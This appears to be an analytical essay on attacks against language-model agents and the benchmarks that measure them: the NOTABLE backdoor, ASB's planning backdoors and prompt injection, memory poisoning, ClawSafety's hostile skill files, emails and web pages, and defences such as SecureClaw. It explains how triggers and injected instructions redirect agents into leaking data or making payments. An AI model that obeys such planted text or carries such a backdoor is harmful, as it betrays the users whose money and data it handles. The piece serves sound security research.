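NOTABLE attacks models that classify text by filling in a blank. To judge a film review, for instance, the model completes a sentence such as "It is a ___ movie", and the word it chooses determines whether the review counts as positive. Earlier attacks planted the backdoor in the model's word embeddings, where retraining easily erased it. NOTABLE instead links the trigger to common answer words, such as "good" or "yes", in the layers that relate the words of a sentence to one another. Many tasks use similar answer words, so the attacker doesn't need to know which task the user will choose.

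After users retrained the models on clean data, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on all six datasets. The models' accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed, so a user who checked only accuracy would have no reason to suspect an attack. Three existing defences also failed to stop it. The main results come from BERT and DistilBERT, which are tiny by current standards and only label text, so a backdoor in them can cause wrong labels but not actions such as payments.

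Hanrong Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, adapted the idea to agents. Their planning backdoor hides the behaviour in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives an agent, without changing the model. When the trigger appears in a user's request, the agent adds the attacker's step to its plan. This can work even with a commercial model whose weights the attacker can't change, as long as the victim runs an agent with the altered prompt. An attacker could distribute such an agent through an unvetted hub like Cerebrum's.

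### Where the attacks enter

ASB includes ten scenarios, such as finance and e-commerce, 400 attack tools, and 13 backbone models. Its attack classes differ in which part of the agent the attacker can reach.

| Attack | Where the attacker's text enters | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Several places at once | 84.30% |
| Direct prompt injection | User prompt | 72.68% |
| Planning backdoor | System prompt | 42.12% |
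| Indirect prompt injection | Tool results | 27.55% |
| Memory poisoning | Stored memory | 7.92% |

In memory poisoning, the attacker plants a false record, such as a bad plan for a past task, for the agent to retrieve later as guidance. The attack fails if the agent retrieves something else or ignores the record, which may partly explain the attack's low success rate.

The attacks need different kinds of access, so their order in the table doesn't show how dangerous they are. An attack that works 28% of the time on every agent that reads a popular page could do more damage than one that works 73% of the time but needs each victim to paste in a prompt.

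The defences in ASB helped only partly. The best one against direct injection reduced ASR from 78.38% to 44.45%. The starting figure is higher than the 72.68% in the table because it covers one form of direct injection, while the table's figure is an average over five.

### Safe or just incapable?

Mixtral had the lowest ASR of the 13 models, at 19.01%, but it also completed none of the users' tasks when nobody was attacking it. An agent that can't use its tools properly is hard to turn against its user, for the same reason that it is useless. ASB therefore has a combined score, net resilient performance (NRP):

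NRP = success rate without attack × (1 − ASR)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed every task when not under attack and had an average ASR of 56.44%, so its score is 100% × (1 − 0.5644) = 43.56%. Mixtral looks much safer on ASR alone, at 19.01%, but it completed none of the tasks even when not under attack, so its score is 0% × (1 − 0.1901) = 0%.

A weakness of NRP is that it penalizes lost usefulness and lost security equally. An agent that completes half its tasks and never obeys an attacker scores 50%, the same as one that completes every task and obeys half the attackers. The traveller would probably prefer the first, since a failed booking is less serious than a deposit sent to a thief. NRP also combines ASR with task success measured without attacks, so it doesn't show how often an agent under attack finishes the user's task.

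Defences with the same ASR can differ greatly in how many of the users' tasks agents complete while under attack. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, ran 2,000 ASB attacks on agents using GPT-4o-mini and compared several defences. Faramesh and their own defence, SecureClaw, both reduced ASR to zero, but agents under attack completed only 3.7% of the users' tasks with Faramesh and 88.9% with SecureClaw.

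### What counts as a successful attack

ASB puts the attack tools in the agent's toolkit before the test begins and counts an attack as successful if the agent calls one. The tools are simulated, so calling them doesn't leak data or transfer money.

Real agents rarely have ready-made attack tools like those in ASB. The traveller's booking agent has a payment tool but no separate tool for theft, so the dishonest hotel owner needs the agent to use the payment tool to pay the wrong account. ASB's assumption could make ASR too high, because a ready-made attack tool saves the attacker the work of misusing an ordinary one. It could also make ASR too low, because an unfamiliar tool might look more suspicious to the model than another hotel payment. ASB's results can't show which effect is larger.

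Counting tool calls can also produce badly wrong numbers when attacks and ordinary tasks use the same tools. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a different benchmark that counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a certain tool, for any purpose. An agent that ignored the attack and ran a database query for its user could therefore count as compromised. Shaw rescored 258 recorded runs by checking the instructions the agent had sent to each tool, and ASR fell from 21.7% to 1.2%.

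ASB avoids the worst of this because its attack tools are separate from the ones users' tasks need. But the separation creates a different problem, because a defence could score an ASR of 0% without disrupting users' tasks just by blocking all 400 attack tools. That defence wouldn't work for the booking agent, which needs its payment tool.

*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar objection to agent benchmarks in general. It argues that whether an action is safe or harmful depends on who authorized it. One author reviewed all 45 attack tasks in two other benchmarks, AgentDojo and WASP, and found a plausible legitimate version of each. Sending someone's passport and bank details to an outside address, for example, could be theft or part of a visa application.

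The authors propose four questions to ask about each action:

- Did the instruction come from someone entitled to give it?
- Is the agent's overall goal an authorized one?
- Does this action serve that goal?
- Does the information stay where it is allowed to go?

The hotel owner's hidden line fails the first question because a web listing has no authority over the traveller's agent. The same payment would pass if the traveller had asked for it.

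The objection is strongest against defences that look for harmful-sounding text, since the same words can be an attack or an ordinary request. It is weaker against ASB's scoring of indirect injection, because the researchers planted the instruction and so know that the user didn't ask for the attack tool. Some of ASB's attack tasks are "non-aggressive" and might look harmless out of context, but they are still unauthorized in the test. Siu and colleagues also didn't audit ASB, and imagining a legitimate reason for an action doesn't show that such requests are common.

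ASB's scoring of direct injection is harder to defend, because an agent that follows the whole prompt is doing what its user appears to want. Siu and colleagues count such compliance as a violation only when the request conflicts with higher-priority rules or falls outside what the agent is allowed to do. ASB's 72.68% may therefore partly measure ordinary instruction-following. A fairer test would include users who do want the unusual action and penalize agents that refuse them.

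Such a test would still not identify whose instruction an agent has followed. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define functions that would trace an action to the inputs that caused it and those inputs to their sources. They present these functions as theoretical requirements and acknowledge that perfect versions may not exist, because the cause of an action has to be inferred from the workings of a neural network. Their framework defines an attack better than ASB does, but does not yet provide a way to measure one in a running agent.

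### ClawSafety

ClawSafety, from April 2026, is less artificial than ASB. Wei and colleagues tested agents in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant with access to its user's files, email and programs. They built detailed workspaces for software engineering, finance, healthcare, law and running computer systems. Each of the 120 scenarios puts hostile content in a web page, an email or a skill file, which gives the agent working instructions. The agent does ordinary work for most of the conversation, which lasts up to 64 turns. An attack counts as successful only if the agent fully carries out the harmful action, such as putting confidential values in an email draft.

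The team ran every scenario three times and used the majority result. They tested five models on OpenClaw and also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on two other frameworks, for a total of 2,520 trials.

| Model and framework | Skill file | Email | Web page | Overall ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenClaw | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenClaw | 72.5% | 55.0% | 37.5% | 55.0% |
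| Kimi K2.5, OpenClaw | 77.5% | 60.0% | 45.0% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek V3, OpenClaw | 82.5% | 67.5% | 52.5% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | 90.0% | 75.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, NemoClaw | 58.3% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 45.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Nanobot | 50.0% | 62.5% | 33.3% | 48.6% |

On OpenClaw, all five models were most vulnerable to attacks in skill files and least vulnerable to attacks in web pages. This makes sense, because an agent is supposed to follow its skill files. That also makes the problem hard to fix, since an agent that treated every skill file as untrusted would be much less useful.

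Results also varied by type of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded credentials or carried out a destructive action, while GPT-5.1 did each in at least 60% of the relevant cases. But Sonnet did leak data in 65% of the cases designed to cause leaks. Longer conversations made both models more vulnerable. On a small sample of finance cases, Sonnet's attack success rate rose from 50.0% with 10 turns to 77.5% with 64, so a short safety test could seriously understate the risk.

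The researchers repeatedly refined the hostile content against leading models, so the benchmark contains attacks that had already shown promise. This is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but it makes these rates higher than a random attacker would achieve on a first attempt. They do not estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

Wei and colleagues conclude that evaluators should test the model and framework as a pair, because changing only the framework raised Sonnet's rate from 40.0% to 48.6%. On Nanobot, email also replaced skill files as the most effective attack route.

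The conclusion is plausible, since the framework controls what the model reads and which tools it can use, but this comparison supports it only weakly. It covers one model, and a gap of 8.6 points could easily be chance with so few scenarios. The percentages are also puzzling, because 40 scenarios for each route, each scored by majority, can't produce 33.3% or 58.3%. Those figures would fit 24 scenarios for each route, or a count of individual trials, and either would make the comparison with the OpenClaw results less direct. The difference between models is much better supported, because 40% and 75% of 120 scenarios are 48 and 90 successful attacks.

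### Newer models

ASB's results are now mainly of historical interest, and companies have also replaced most of the models tested in ClawSafety. Later tests show that some newer models resist some attacks very well, but they don't support a single figure for how safe agents have become.

Shaw found that GPT-5.6 Terra, with no added defence, obeyed one of 43 indirect injections, or 2.3%. The sample is small enough that the true rate on similar tasks could plausibly be as high as 12%. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and Shaw warns against treating a low rate under such attacks as robustness, since attackers who know the defence can adapt to it. In the same study, a small open model obeyed none of the attacks, though it read the planted text in 41 of the 43 and so, unlike Mixtral in ASB, had the chance to obey. An earlier evaluation had put its rate at 62.8%, largely because of bad scoring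 and attack texts that never reached the agent.

Newer models still did badly on ASB itself. Ma and Schmid report undefended ASRs of 49.8% for Claude Sonnet 4, 64.6% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 85.4% for Qwen3.7-Plus. They used their own test software, so comparing these numbers with the 2024 averages can't show a trend. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra are different models, but they belong to the same generation, so differences between the tests probably explain much of the gap between 64.6% and 2.3%.

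*Adaptive Adversaries*, from July 2026, uses LLMs as attackers that can change their approach over several turns. It reports overall attack success rates of 7.94% for Claude Opus 4.6, 9.52% for GPT-5.4 and 16.83% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' order can reverse depending on the type of attack, so a company choosing a model by its average could pick the worse one for its purpose. In repeat tests of whether an agent could protect a secret, attackers beat Opus in 30 of 60 attempts and Gemini in 3. When attackers claimed false authority, they beat Gemini in 26 of 60 attempts and Opus in none.

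None of these results covers Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so they can't show how the strongest agents in the OSWorld tests would respond to an attack.

### Would AIOS stop these attacks?

Hanrong Zhang and colleagues built their test agents on the AIOS code, but they didn't compare attacks with AIOS's protections switched on and off. Whether those protections work against the attacks therefore has to be judged from AIOS's design.

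Prompt injection misuses permissions that the agent legitimately has. If the booking agent reads the hotel owner's hidden line and asks to pay the wrong account, it is using its own tool on its own task. AIOS's privilege groups cover only access to other agents' data, so they would not block the request. They also would not stop the agent from emailing the traveller's passport scan if the line told it to and it already had access to the scan.

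The groups could still limit the damage. A hijacked booking agent couldn't read the history of a tax agent in another group. The groups could also stop one agent from poisoning another's memory, but they couldn't stop an agent from saving hostile text it found on the web. They would do little against the planning backdoor, because the altered system prompt is part of the agent that the user chose to run.

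User confirmation is more promising against some attacks, because an attentive user could catch an injected deletion. But *AIOS*'s list of irreversible operations omits payments and outgoing emails, which are equally hard to undo. In ClawSafety, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also least able to resist attacks that leak data, and these need not delete or overwrite anything.

NemoClaw runs OpenClaw with extra limits on files and network traffic, roughly the kind of protection an operating system offers. Sonnet's ASR was 45.8% on NemoClaw and 40.0% on ordinary OpenClaw. This comparison is limited, indirect evidence and has the problems already described, but it gives no sign that isolation alone stops an agent from putting confidential information into a document it is allowed to write.

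SecureClaw is the closest available test of a stronger kernel-like design. The agent sees only a short summary of sensitive data and a reference number, which a trusted program outside the model can exchange for the full data. No other component can make that exchange, send an email or make a payment. The program compares each request, including the recipient, with the exact version that a policy approved, and rejects any change. With these checks, none of the 2,000 ASB attacks succeeded. On AgentDojo, ASR fell from 31.48% to 0.64%, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 70.1% to 60.8%.

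This supports the idea behind AIOS, that software outside the model should control what an agent can do. It doesn't show that AIOS's checks are strong enough, because AIOS doesn't tie approval to an exact request and its agents may be able to bypass the kernel. Even SecureClaw depends on its policy, and Ma and Schmid don't claim that the policy allows only what the user wanted. If the policy let the booking agent pay any account named in a hotel listing, the dishonest owner could still collect the deposit.
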